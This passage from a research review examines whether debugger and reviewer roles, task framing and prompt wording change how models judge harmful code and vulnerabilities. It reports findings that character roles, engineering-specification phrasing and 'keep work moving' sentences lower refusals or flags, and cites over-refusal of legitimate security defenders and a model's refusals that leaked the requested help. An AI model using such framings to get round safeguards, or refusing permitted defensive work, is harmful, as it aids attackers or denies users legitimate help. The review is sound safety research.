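The roles had a clearer effect on knowledge. On a large multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with minimal expert roles and 66.3% with long ones. Recognising spyware from its code also takes knowledge, so a role could conceivably make a model worse at it without changing how often the model refuses openly harmful requests. The study did not test this.

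### Separating caution from recognition

In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of prompting four models. Their safety test included both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. A plain prompt instructed the model to answer directly and safely, and to refuse whatever violated safety policies. A role prompt cast the model as a careful, safety-conscious assistant and included the model's own acknowledgement of the role, written beforehand. With GPT-4.1, they also tried a "typical reasonable adult" in place of the safety-conscious assistant.

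The table shows the refusal rates, with sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) calculated by treating each refusal as a flag.

| Model | Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Plain | 51.3% | 3.0% | 1.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 | Safety-conscious assistant | 70.0% | 3.3% | 2.36 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | Typical reasonable adult | 60.0% | 0.8% | 2.66 | 1.08 |
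| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain | 90.0% | 29.3% | 1.83 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Safety-conscious assistant | 88.9% | 26.7% | 1.84 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 25.9% | 1.0% | 1.68 | 1.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety-conscious assistant | 69.0% | 7.5% | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain | 30.9% | 1.0% | 1.83 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Safety-conscious assistant | 79.2% | 9.2% | 2.14 | 0.26 |

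In Gemini and DeepSeek, the safety role mainly lowered the threshold for refusing. The criterion fell by more than 1, while sensitivity rose by about 0.3 at most. Gupta and Tanwisuth found a similar pattern for system prompts that didn't assign a profession. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.0% to 7.5% in Gemini and to 9.2% in DeepSeek. Claude was already refusing more than a quarter of the harmless requests, and the role hardly affected it. Thomas and colleagues describe the role as making models safer without measurably reducing helpfulness, because a test that pooled the four models found no significant change in refusals of harmless requests (p = .819).

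The ordinary adult role is the most useful comparison for the debugger role because it shows what happens when a role stops mentioning safety. GPT-4.1 complied with 40% of the harmful requests as an ordinary adult, up from 30% as a safety-conscious assistant. This increase doesn't by itself show weaker harm assessment, because the model also refused fewer harmless requests. There is no sign that it became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its sensitivity was, if anything, higher, although that may be chance, since it refused harmless requests so rarely that a few replies could change the result noticeably.

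Even these figures depend on what counts as a refusal. The team checked 1,413 replies by hand, mostly because the automatic judges disagreed or the case looked borderline. The reviewers overruled the judge model in about a quarter of the cases with complete records. One common reason was that a reply refused and then gave usable help.

The same study tested moral judgement separately from refusal. Models judged whether everyday acts were acceptable, in the role of a typical reasonable adult. In all four models, accuracy was within about one percentage point of accuracy with the plain prompt. A harder version used slightly edited scenarios, and some of the edits changed the right answer. For example, replacing shampoo in someone's coffee with sugar turned a harmful act into a nearly identical harmless one. The role changed accuracy on the edited scenarios by between −2.5 and +1 points, so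 a role with no moral or technical specialty left judgement nearly unchanged.

The role of ethics professor had a larger effect. When models judged who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, it raised their agreement with the site's users by 6 to 11 points. This suggests that a role can change a moral assessment as well as the decision to refuse, though part of the gain may come from tuning the role prompt. The team collected several acknowledgements of a role from each model and kept the one that produced the most accurate answers on a separate set of questions, but did not tune the plain prompt this way.

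### Characters far from the assistant

The clearest sign of lower sensitivity would be a role that made a model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Luz de Araujo and his colleagues found this pattern in seven models that played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They used XSTest, whose 450 prompts include unsafe questions and safe ones with similar wording, such as how to kill a neighbour and how to kill (stop) a Python script. At the start of a conversation, models playing a character answered more of the unsafe questions and refused more of the safe ones than models without a role.

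This doesn't necessarily mean that the models had become worse at judging harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address because Juno wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant", a reason that fits the character and has nothing to do with danger. Answers to unsafe questions were sometimes harmless too. A model playing Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, was asked how to snipe a politician and talked about exposing the politician's failings. The automatic judge applied the scoring rules reliably, agreeing with a human on 98% of a sample, but the rules counted any attempt to answer as compliance, even a joke. The scores therefore don't distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones.

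Over conversations of more than 100 rounds, the models gradually refused more of the unsafe questions, until they behaved much like models without a role. They lost the character sooner when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when users interviewed the character. In the interviews, refusals of safe questions increased further. One model, playing a witch, at first explained how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

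If the same happened to a debugger, a role prompt would matter less and less over a long session. But a recipe takes a vampire out of character, while a crash report gives a debugger more of the work its role describes. The debugger role might therefore last much longer, or the conversation might come to have the same effect as the prompt.

### Where debuggers and reviewers lie

Whether the findings about vampires apply to debuggers depends partly on how far each role takes a model from its usual character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this for 275 roles in three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they gave the model five system prompts and asked 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work. They then averaged the model's activations,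 the numbers it computes internally while producing text, over its replies in each role, and did the same for its replies as its ordinary self.

The roles differed most along a line with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. This line was very similar in all three models. The ordinary assistant lay about 3% of the line's length from the reviewers' end. The Assistant Axis, which the researchers defined as the activation direction from the average role to the ordinary assistant, nearly coincides with this line.

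"Reviewer" was among the five roles closest to the assistant's end in Qwen and Llama, and so was "engineer" in Gemma. "Debugger" was one of 50 roles that the researchers chose for another experiment because they lie near the assistant. When they asked Qwen its name in the debugger role, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. It called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience, only after they pushed its activations away from the assistant.

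Coding conversations have little effect on a model's character. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual assistant character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI.

A model's position on the axis is related to how it responds to harmful requests. The researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then asked something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The second reply was harmful more often when the first lay further from the assistant, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, and very rarely when the first lay near the assistant's end. The role's content also mattered, since angels and demons lie about equally far from the assistant but demons gave more harmful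 answers.

The debugger and reviewer roles therefore probably don't weaken refusals by turning the model into a different character. A model in either role seems to remain roughly the same assistant, with a narrower job. The ransomware question was openly harmful, though, so the model didn't have to work out what a program was for. The questions used to map the roles were also about attitudes and experiences rather than code. And differences between characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary conversations. The rest probably reflects what a reply is about and how it is written, and a debugger's checklist could change both. The results are therefore weaker evidence against a change in what the model pays attention to than against a change of character.

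### Concrete words and moral judgement

If models responded to a focus on means as the argument assumes, their moral judgements should become milder when they reason in concrete terms. The closest available test is *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), which gave six models dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. Each model rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7, and wrote an argument, either alone or in discussion with one or two copies of itself. The main finding was that groups accepted harming one person to benefit others more readily than single models did.

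The team also scored how concrete the arguments were, using published ratings of English words from 1 (most abstract, like "freedom") to 5 (most concrete, like "rock"). The correlation between concreteness and acceptability was 0.08 for single models, −0.03 for pairs and −0.04 for groups of three. Only the single-model correlation has the predicted sign, and it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Acceptability correlated more strongly with how far an argument focused on harm (−0.19, −0.16 and −0.16, in the same order), and models that wrote more about harm tended to rate the act as less acceptable.

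The weak results for concreteness don't rule out a larger effect. The arguments' average scores all fell between about 2.0 and 2.6, and such a narrow range can weaken a correlation. Nobody told the models to think about steps or purposes, either. Concreteness also differs from construal level. For example, "read her messages" uses concrete words to state the spying program's purpose, while "resolve the null reference exception" uses abstract words to describe a step. Researchers could test the premise better by giving models the how/why exercise that psychologists gave to students, then asking the models to judge harmful and harmless programs.

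### Silence in a professional role

A role can also stop a model from mentioning something it can state. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 models where their expertise came from. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of replies when they had no professional role, but in 36.2% when given the role of neurosurgeon, financial adviser, small business owner or classical musician. Some models in these roles described medical training they had never had.

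The models could still say what they were. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, acknowledgements rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised them only to 26.2%. The studies of programmers showed a similar contrast between specific and general instructions.

Diep's prompts may have produced more silence than a debugger prompt would, because they gave the model a false human past. One told it that it had 25 years of experience. The effect also varied by role, with 60.1% of replies acknowledging being an AI in the financial adviser role and 24.0% in the neurosurgeon role. A debugger has no such reason to hide what it knows about the spying program. If asked, a debugger that fixes the crash without mentioning the partner might immediately say whom the program could hurt.

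A role's purpose seems to affect refusals more than whether the model has a role at all. Refusals changed most when the role concerned safety or gave the model a different identity. A debugger role does neither, so it will probably have little effect on refusals of openly harmful requests. Its effect is less certain when the model has to infer the harm from code, because these experiments hardly tested that. If refusals did fall in such cases, the fall alone would not prove that the model's harm assessment was weaker, as GPT-4.1's results in the role of an ordinary adult show.

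## Writing, fixing and reviewing harmful code

A model told to act as a debugger is usually also given code to fix, and the repair task alone might lower refusals. To measure the task's effect, researchers would have to keep the program's harmful purpose the same, change only what the model is asked to do with the code, and count refusals and warnings.

Existing studies only approximate this test. Some compare two coding tasks that both involve writing something, and others compare tasks whose requests also differ in vocabulary. They show that refusals depend heavily on the task, but the task interfering with the model's harm assessment is only one possible explanation.

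### Offensive words in names and comments

In *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave five models two coding tasks that used the same 100 harmful words and phrases. These covered 13 kinds of harm, including insults, self-harm and scams. In the refactoring task, the model had to put the harmful words into a harmless Java program by changing its names or structure, without changing what the program did. One prompt, for example, asked it to rename a variable to an insult. In the comment task, the model had to add the words as a comment.

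Four of the models were small and specialised in code, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI. The table gives the average share of each kind of reply.

| Reply | Refactoring | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful words, no warning | 65.9% | 66.9% |
| Harmful words and a warning | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| A warning, no harmful words | 7.5% | 20.5% |
| Neither | 26.0% | 11.2% |

All five models declined with a warning more often when asked to write a comment than when asked to refactor code. Tan and colleagues suggest that refactoring is harder and that the effort may distract a model from checking for harmful content. If they are right, this is close to what the argument predicts for a debugger, who concentrates on making the change without considering what the code contains.

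However, the harmful words reached the output about equally often in both tasks. The main difference was that refactoring drew fewer refusals and more replies with neither harmful words nor a warning, which were 14.8 percentage points more common. Many of those replies were failures. For example, CodeLlama tended to explain the code when a refactoring was too complicated for it. A model that can't do a task has less reason to refuse it, so a lack of skill may explain some of the missing refusals.

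The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. CodeLlama refused with a warning more often in the comment task (34.9% against 13.2%), but it also complied without a warning more often (53.8% against 38.1%), because it failed much less. Only CodeGemma and Qwen2.5-Coder produced clearly less harmful output when they wrote comments. Distraction remains a reasonable explanation for those two.

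Spelling could also matter, but it explains little of the difference between the tasks. Names in a program can't contain spaces, so Tan and colleagues ran the words of each phrase together, which made phrases harder to recognise. In refactoring, models used phrases without a warning 73.2% of the time, compared with 64.1% for single words. But even when the harmful material was a single word, only about 8.5% of refactoring replies contained a warning, compared with about 22% of all comment replies.

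To remedy this, Tan and colleagues added a step to Qwen2.5-Coder that checks a request for harmful content before the model responds. Refusals with a warning rose from 5.9% to 34.5% in refactoring but barely changed in the comment task, from 15.8% to 16.0%. We would expect this if refactoring had been distracting the model from a check it already made when writing comments. But distraction doesn't explain why refusals became about twice as common in refactoring as in the comment task, since both tasks used the same words. The step also relies on function calling, which lets a model use outside tools, so part of the improvement may come from the tool.

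The harm in this study is also much easier to recognise than the purpose of a program, because the offensive word appears in the request itself and a model can spot it without understanding the code. Neither task involved fixing or reviewing anything harmful, since every program was harmless until the model changed it.

### Malicious requests to coding agents

If working on code made models generally less attentive to harm, models specialised in code might handle harmful requests worse than general ones. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming requests, including some for spyware. Models specialised in code did no better than general ones, while larger models tended to give fewer harmful replies. The study excluded vague requests and those with legitimate uses, so its results concern requests whose harmful purpose was plain, which is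 rarely true of a request to fix a crash.

Newer models refuse most of the openly malicious coding requests that their developers test them on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test of the model as an agent in Claude Code. The test includes 61 malicious requests, some of them for malware or for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 requests are either harmless or dual-use, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities, which has legitimate uses but could also help an attacker. Anthropic ran each request ten times, without the extra safeguards it may add in its products.

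The table also gives sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), where a hit is a refusal of a malicious request and a false alarm is a failure to help with a permitted one.

| Model | Malicious refused | Permitted completed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 3.44 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 3.73 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 3.19 | 0.27 |
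| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 3.65 | 0.50 |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests, but nothing here suggests that it was worse at distinguishing them from permitted ones. It seems to have had a higher threshold for refusing. The sensitivity figures are rough because Opus 5 failed to help in only about two of 610 runs with permitted requests, and some of those failures may not have been refusals. The 6.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on malicious requests is also only about four of the 61 prompts.

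The same card shows that how models rank on refusals can depend on the setting. Opus 5, which refused least as a coding agent, refused 93.75% of 112 malicious tasks in a separate test of computer use, the most of the four models. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%. The two tests used different requests and tools, so coding itself may not be the cause of the difference.

These results don't settle how a model behaves when it is asked to debug. The card's examples of malicious requests all ask the model to create something, whereas someone who asks for a repair has usually built the harmful part already. The figures also date from September 2026, before Anthropic released the 5.2 versions, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

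The Claude Code tests in the card don't show whether a reminder to look for malicious code would restore refusals that a coding task had suppressed. Anthropic ran all of them with Claude Code's system prompt in place, so the results can't show how often the models would refuse without it, or what a specific instruction about malicious files would add. The closest evidence comes from ordinary conversation on Anthropic's chat service, where the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer exchanges. This makes it plausible that a reminder would help a coding agent too, and the extra check that Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder supports the same idea.

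Anthropic's sample debugger and reviewer are subagents, which run without Claude Code's main system prompt. If that prompt contributes to the refusal rate of about 90%, a debugger subagent might refuse less often because it lacks those instructions. A researcher who compared it with the main agent could easily mistake this for an effect of the debugger role.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

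Evidence from security work suggests that models refuse more than a few requests to analyse malware, which would be unlikely if they ignored harm whenever they had to work out how code functions. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study of 2,390 real interactions between language models and students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. The students had to keep live systems running while professional hackers attacked them with the organisers' permission. All of the students' requests were legitimate.

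The models refused 12.2% of the time overall, but the rate varied greatly by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

Malware analysis is the closest of these tasks to reviewing harmful code, since the analyst reads someone else's program to find out what it does. Models refused about a third of malware analysis requests, nearly three times the overall rate. Analysing malicious code evidently doesn't stop a model from reacting to signs of danger.

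Nobody in the study was asking for help with an attack, so every refusal was a false alarm. Without malicious requests for comparison, the results can't show whether the refusals came from poor judgement of harm or from a low threshold for refusing.

Campbell attributes most of the pattern to vocabulary. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". This held even when the students explained that they were defending a system in an exercise. Requests about logs rarely contain such words, and models refused none of these requests.

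Differences in vocabulary could make the debugger role appear to suppress harm assessment. A person asking for spyware has to describe it, and may use words like "hidden" or "monitor". Someone whose spyware crashes on photographs can ask for help with image files and an error message, leaving anything incriminating in the code. If the model refused the first request and fixed the crash, the difference could come from the wording of the requests rather than the model's role. Researchers could check this by putting the same description of the program in both requests.

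Telling a model that a request was authorised made it more likely to refuse. When the researchers removed statements of authorisation from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models treat such statements as a sign that the task is dangerous. A prompt such as "You are an authorised security reviewer" might likewise make a model more suspicious than a prompt with no role would.

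The effect of a professional setting may differ between models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, and somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse. A professional setting could lower the refusal rate of a model like that, so a study of the debugger and reviewer roles would have to report each model separately.

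### Requests that sound like routine work

The same request can also be worded to sound more or less settled, regardless of whether it contains words that suggest danger. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) studied this in *Refusing the Impossible* with programming requests that nobody could fulfil, because they either named a software package that didn't exist or asked for something mathematically impossible. The correct response was to say so, but the 17 openly available models produced made-up or impossible code in 54% of their replies.

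Dasu and colleagues framed the requests in ten ways. Models fabricated code for 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation and 63% of requests about modernising an existing service, compared with 43% when the user was learning a programming language and 44% when the user asked a quick, casual question. The rate was 52% when the request mentioned a deadline and 56% when it mentioned a technical lead's instructions, so pressure doesn't seem to be the main influence. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models are less critical when a request sounds like work somebody has already approved than when it sounds like an open question.

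This study is about impossibility, so it gives only indirect evidence about harm. But a similar mechanism could affect a model asked to debug code. A request to fix a crash implies that somebody has already decided the program should exist. The model might then accept the project as settled and deal only with the fault, even though its ability to recognise the harm is unchanged.

The results fit less well with the idea that attention to "how" is the problem. The casual and learner frames drew the fewest fabrications, even though casual users asked how to do something and learners' requests included "Could you show me how?" Documentation requests, by contrast, asked for a short example. This is very different from the how/why exercise in psychology, because the word "how" is part of the request and may not change the way a model represents the task. Still, asking how to do something clearly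 doesn't make a model accept whatever it reads.

One of the ten frames is labeled "review", and models fabricated code for 61% of the requests in it. That figure is not evidence about the reviewer role, because the prompt in that frame was a task with an instruction to write the implementation. None of the ten frames included an instruction to judge existing code.

Another weakness of the comparison between frames is that each request appeared in only one frame, with 21 to 32 requests per frame, so part of the gap may come from differences between the requests. The request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, more than twice as much as the choice of model. However, the order of the frames stayed the same when Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request. The gap between documentation and the two question frames was about 21 points, with an interval of 8 to 34 points, so the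 effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Models in the impossible-request study were mainly too trusting. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, whereas Campbell's defenders were often refused unnecessarily. The contrast makes sense if models react to what a request looks like, since a plausible package name looks fine even when the package doesn't exist, and a student's question about an exploit looks harmful even when it isn't. In the impossible-request study, models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time but fabricated code for 94% of requests that named a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript package.

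The wording of a request also affects whether models refuse to help with harmful code. *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that openly available models refused harmful requests far less often when the requests were written as engineering specifications.

### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, explain why the effect of the task can't be isolated by comparing refusal rates from different studies, such as one on writing malware and another on completing it. They reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious coding requests, of 100 to 12,662 prompts each. The sets differ in how they define malware and what they count as a refusal. Some present a single request, some spread it over several messages, and some have an agent carry out a series of actions. None reports the standard measure of agreement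 between several judges that Young and Moody recommend.

They therefore declined to calculate a combined refusal rate, which would have had no clear meaning. Their review includes only sets that ask models to produce malicious code, so it would exclude a test in which a model comments on someone else's spyware. Even a perfect comparison of the thirteen sets would leave out much of what a reviewer does.

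Comparisons within a single set avoid some of these problems. RMCBench asks models to write malicious programs from a description and also to complete or translate existing malicious code. The same research team chose the requests and scored the replies, so differences in method matter less. But someone who wants an existing malicious program translated into another language gets different help from someone who starts with nothing, and a difference in refusals doesn't show whether the model accounted for this or failed to recognize what the code was for.

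Young and Moody also describe an unpublished test in which they gave thirteen models specialised in code pairs of matched requests, one for information about a harmful subject and one for a working program. For example, one request might ask how a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) works, and the other might ask for the keylogger itself. The models refused nearly all the requests for information but complied with many of those for code. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

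This is some of the strongest evidence that a coding task can lower refusals, because the amount of help can't explain the gap. A working keylogger is more useful to an attacker than a description of one, so a model that weighed the harm correctly should refuse the code at least as often. The gap could come from distraction by technical work. It could also come from safety training that concentrated on ordinary language, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues raise a similar concern about whether current training makes models safe for software engineering. In that case, the models would have learned to refuse in ordinary language but not in code, without any narrowing of attention.

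The result also makes it less likely that models always refuse less when asked to explain rather than write, since these models refused explanations more often than code. But explaining how keyloggers work in general is different from explaining a particular file, because the person asking about the file may be its target. Fixing and reviewing also differ in the harm they add, as the spying program showed, so a model could refuse one much more often than the other even if its judgement never changed.

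A refusal can also contain some of the help the user asked for. In an Anthropic test unrelated to coding, a user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 to build a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its refusals described how to build such a list.

### Judging what the help would do

Rating how much each request would contribute to an attack before checking whether the model refuses it would make comparisons fairer. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* proposes a method for this rating, although the company designed it to help developers write refusal policies. In the paper's opening example, a user asks a model to find login credentials on a cloud service and delete the records of the search. Three leading models refused one version of the request and complied with another that asked for identical actions but stated a different intention.

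Irregular argues that models should decide by the technical content of a request and give no weight to intentions that anybody can invent. Its security experts rate each request as low, moderate or high on five points:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out by complying
- how much harm could result if the user is an attacker
- how much technical expertise the reply would provide
- how much the reply would help someone defend a system
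- how often legitimate users make such a request

The experts judged that the request for credentials would carry out core steps of a theft, with moderate risk and little benefit to defenders. They rated the technical expertise as low to moderate and thought legitimate users would seldom ask for this combination of actions. A developer can then turn the ratings into a rule, which, if strict, might allow only requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit to defenders. Irregular warns that such a strict rule would block a lot of useful security work.

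The same ratings could help researchers compare coding tasks. If experts rated a repair and a request for new code the same, but models refused the repair much less often, a difference in harm would not obviously explain the gap. Researchers could also identify requests for which a lower refusal rate is appropriate, such as renaming variables in a working program. The ratings are expert opinions, and Irregular doesn't present them as objective measurements, so researchers would need to check that different experts agreed.

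On this approach, adding "You are a debugger" should make no difference if the program and the requested change stay the same, because it doesn't change the technical content. A model that refused without the role but complied when given it would be inconsistent in much the same way as the models in Irregular's example. But it might have recognised the harm in both cases and treated the role as permission.

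The approach has difficulty with harms that depend on who uses a program and against whom. For example, the spying program and its harmless twin could use identical code to forward messages. Sometimes another part of the program reveals its purpose, and sometimes only the user's explanation does. Ignoring false reassurances protects people from dishonest users, but a model that gave no weight to stated intentions would also ignore a user's open admission that he wanted to spy on his partner.

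Irregular also acknowledges that its method rates each request separately, so it can miss an attacker who splits a harmful job into parts that look innocent. This limitation particularly affects debugging because people normally paste in only the function that fails, even when they don't intend to deceive. A function that converts photographs would receive low risk ratings in almost any program, including one that secretly forwards the photographs.

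## How the wording of a review changes what a model flags

The coding tasks in the last section gave users different amounts of help, so a model could have a good reason to refuse one and accept another. Security review avoids this problem because the model only judges whether code contains a vulnerability. Researchers can change a sentence of the instructions while keeping the code and the reviewing task the same. They can also test the repaired version of each vulnerable piece of code, which gives them the false-alarm rate that many studies of refusal lack. These experiments show how wording affects a reviewer, but they can't isolate the effect of the role itself because they don't test a model without one.

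### Verifying compliance or finding violations

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, 2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and 435 fixed counterparts. The system prompt always framed the model as a security reviewer. The model had to say whether each function was vulnerable, yes or no, and explain its answer in at most ten words.

The neutral wording asked the model to review the code and identify whether it was safe or vulnerable. A second wording asked it to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and a third asked it to identify potential violations of those guidelines. Two more added a sentence about consequences before the neutral request. One said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays from false alarms, and the other said that missing vulnerable code can lead to a breach that seriously damages the system and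 its users.

The table shows the share of functions flagged under each wording, averaged over the eight models from their individual rates.

| Wording | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.0% | 64.8% |
| Verify that the code follows guidelines | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| Identify potential violations | 85.1% | 84.7% |
| Neutral, plus the benefit of passing safe code | 43.6% | 39.7% |
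| Neutral, plus the cost of missing a flaw | 68.8% | 65.8% |

Asking for violations instead of compliance raised the hit rate by 19.6 points and the false-alarm rate by 18.3 points. The hit rate also rose in two other programming languages, by about 17 points on 1,242 vulnerable pieces of Java code and 12 points on 970 pieces of Python code. Those sets contain no fixed code, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

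Instructing these models to look for problems produced about as many extra false alarms as extra correct flags. Braz and her colleagues did not make this comparison for human reviewers.

The comparison with neutral wording matters more for the claim about suppression. Asking a model to verify compliance lowered the hit rate by only 3.5 points from neutral, even though the request sounds like routine checking and might be expected to make the model less alert. Asking it to find violations raised the hit rate by 16.1 points, which accounts for most of the 19.6-point gap between the two wordings. Shahriar and colleagues also point out that verifying compliance and finding violations are different tasks, so a model could reasonably answer them differently.

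The sentences about consequences had the opposite pattern. Stressing the consequences of missing a flaw barely changed the hit rate (−0.2 points), while stressing the benefit of passing safe code lowered it by 25.4 points. Llama 3.3 had the largest drop, from 52.2% to 10.6%. Newer commercial models also declined, with GPT 5.2 falling from 90.1% to 69.1%. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with preventing breaches, so a reminder adds little, whereas keeping work moving gives them a new reason to call code safe.

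A change of this kind can be reasonable, because a good judge should want more evidence before raising an alarm if false alarms do more harm. But the sentence gave no reason to think that any particular function was safe, and models missed many vulnerabilities that they had flagged without it.

This result suggests that a debugger role could reduce warnings without narrowing the model's attention. The goal in a debugger prompt is to get the program running, and the prompt usually includes nothing about the downside of helping with a harmful program. If that works like the sentence about delays, the model would flag fewer programs because the prompt places value on getting them to run. An instruction that only describes a technical task might do much less, since asking for compliance had only a small effect.

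### When there is little sensitivity to lose

Shahriar and colleagues also varied who had supposedly written the code and whether an earlier check had passed it. Across all 48 comparisons in C and C++, each one-point rise in the hit rate came with a 0.994-point rise in the false-alarm rate. They compare the effect to a volume knob because it changes how often a model flags code without making the model better at finding vulnerabilities.

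That description fits the data, but the test was poorly suited to detecting a loss of sensitivity. With the neutral wording, d′ calculated from the eight models' rates ranged from −0.06 to 0.55, and it was below 0.15 for all five open models. A model with a d′ near zero flags fixed code nearly as often as vulnerable code, so anything that raises one rate must also raise the other, and sensitivity can hardly fall when it is already so low.

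Wording may also have affected more than the threshold. In all three commercial models, d′ was lower when the prompt asked for violations than when it was neutral. It fell from 0.21 to 0.07 in GPT 5.2, from 0.27 to 0.05 in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.55 to 0.27 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each drop is less than twice its approximate standard error, so none is clear on its own.

When the prompt asked Mistral Small 3 to verify compliance, the model flagged 81.0% of the fixed functions but only 66.2% of the vulnerable ones. The wording may have changed what the model was judging, since a function can be free of the known vulnerability and still break a coding guideline. Similarly, a model framed as a debugger might treat "Is anything wrong with this program?" as a question about whether the program crashes.

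A model can flag more code without understanding more of it. When the prompt named a principal security engineer as the author, GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe under both the neutral prompt and one naming a junior developer. It identified the real flaw in two of them and part of the flaw in two others. In the remaining five, it described a problem that was not there.

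Changes in opposite directions also offset each other in some of the averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed almost unaffected by the author's rank, but it flagged 12 vulnerable functions only when the author was junior and 15 others only when the author was senior.

### Asking for an explanation and a fix

We can learn more from a task that models perform well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Five models, in the role of a senior engineer specialising in code review, judged whether each solution met its written requirement. They gave a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict followed by an explanation and a fix if they rejected the code.

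Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell faulty solutions from correct ones. On HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, it rejected 97.6% of the faulty solutions and 26.2% of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected 99.4% and 36.0%. If a rejection counts as a flag, d′ rose from 2.61 to 2.86, a change well within what chance could produce, and c fell from −0.67 to −1.07. On MBPP, a larger set, d′ stayed at 1.29 while c fell slightly. So even when a model's sensitivity was high enough to fall noticeably, the longer request mainly lowered its threshold for rejecting code.

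The effect on GPT-4o was much larger. The share of correct HumanEval solutions it rejected rose from 26.2% to 73.2%, and it no longer accepted the few faulty solutions it had accepted before. The two smaller open models were less consistent. For example, asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation made it accept more of the faulty HumanEval solutions, but asking for a fix as well made it accept fewer.

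Some apparent changes in a model's threshold are really a bias towards one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reversed its question and found that four of 16 models had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they were biased towards answering "No". A general shift towards one word can't explain the review results, because asking the model to look for problems or repair them tended to produce more flags both in Shahriar and colleagues' study, where a flag was a "yes", and in Jin and Chen's, where it was a "no".

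The request for a fix, which is the closest of these wordings to a debugger's task, made models more likely to judge that the code didn't work. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, and in another 14% it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. A model looking for this kind of fault might find more ways the spying program could crash and still not consider the harm to the woman whose messages it forwards.

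### Telling the model that the code is secure

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) begins with a controlled study of six models. The study used 247 vulnerable files and 250 patched ones from real projects, and presented each file with five framings. One was neutral, two suggested, weakly or strongly, that the code contained a vulnerability, and two suggested that it was secure. The stronger of the two reassurances was that a specific type of vulnerability was absent. The task and answer format stayed the same.

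Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how to separate the threshold from sensitivity in published results. With neutral wording, it flagged 97.4% of the vulnerable files and 95.7% of the patched ones. The corresponding z-scores are 1.943 and 1.717, so

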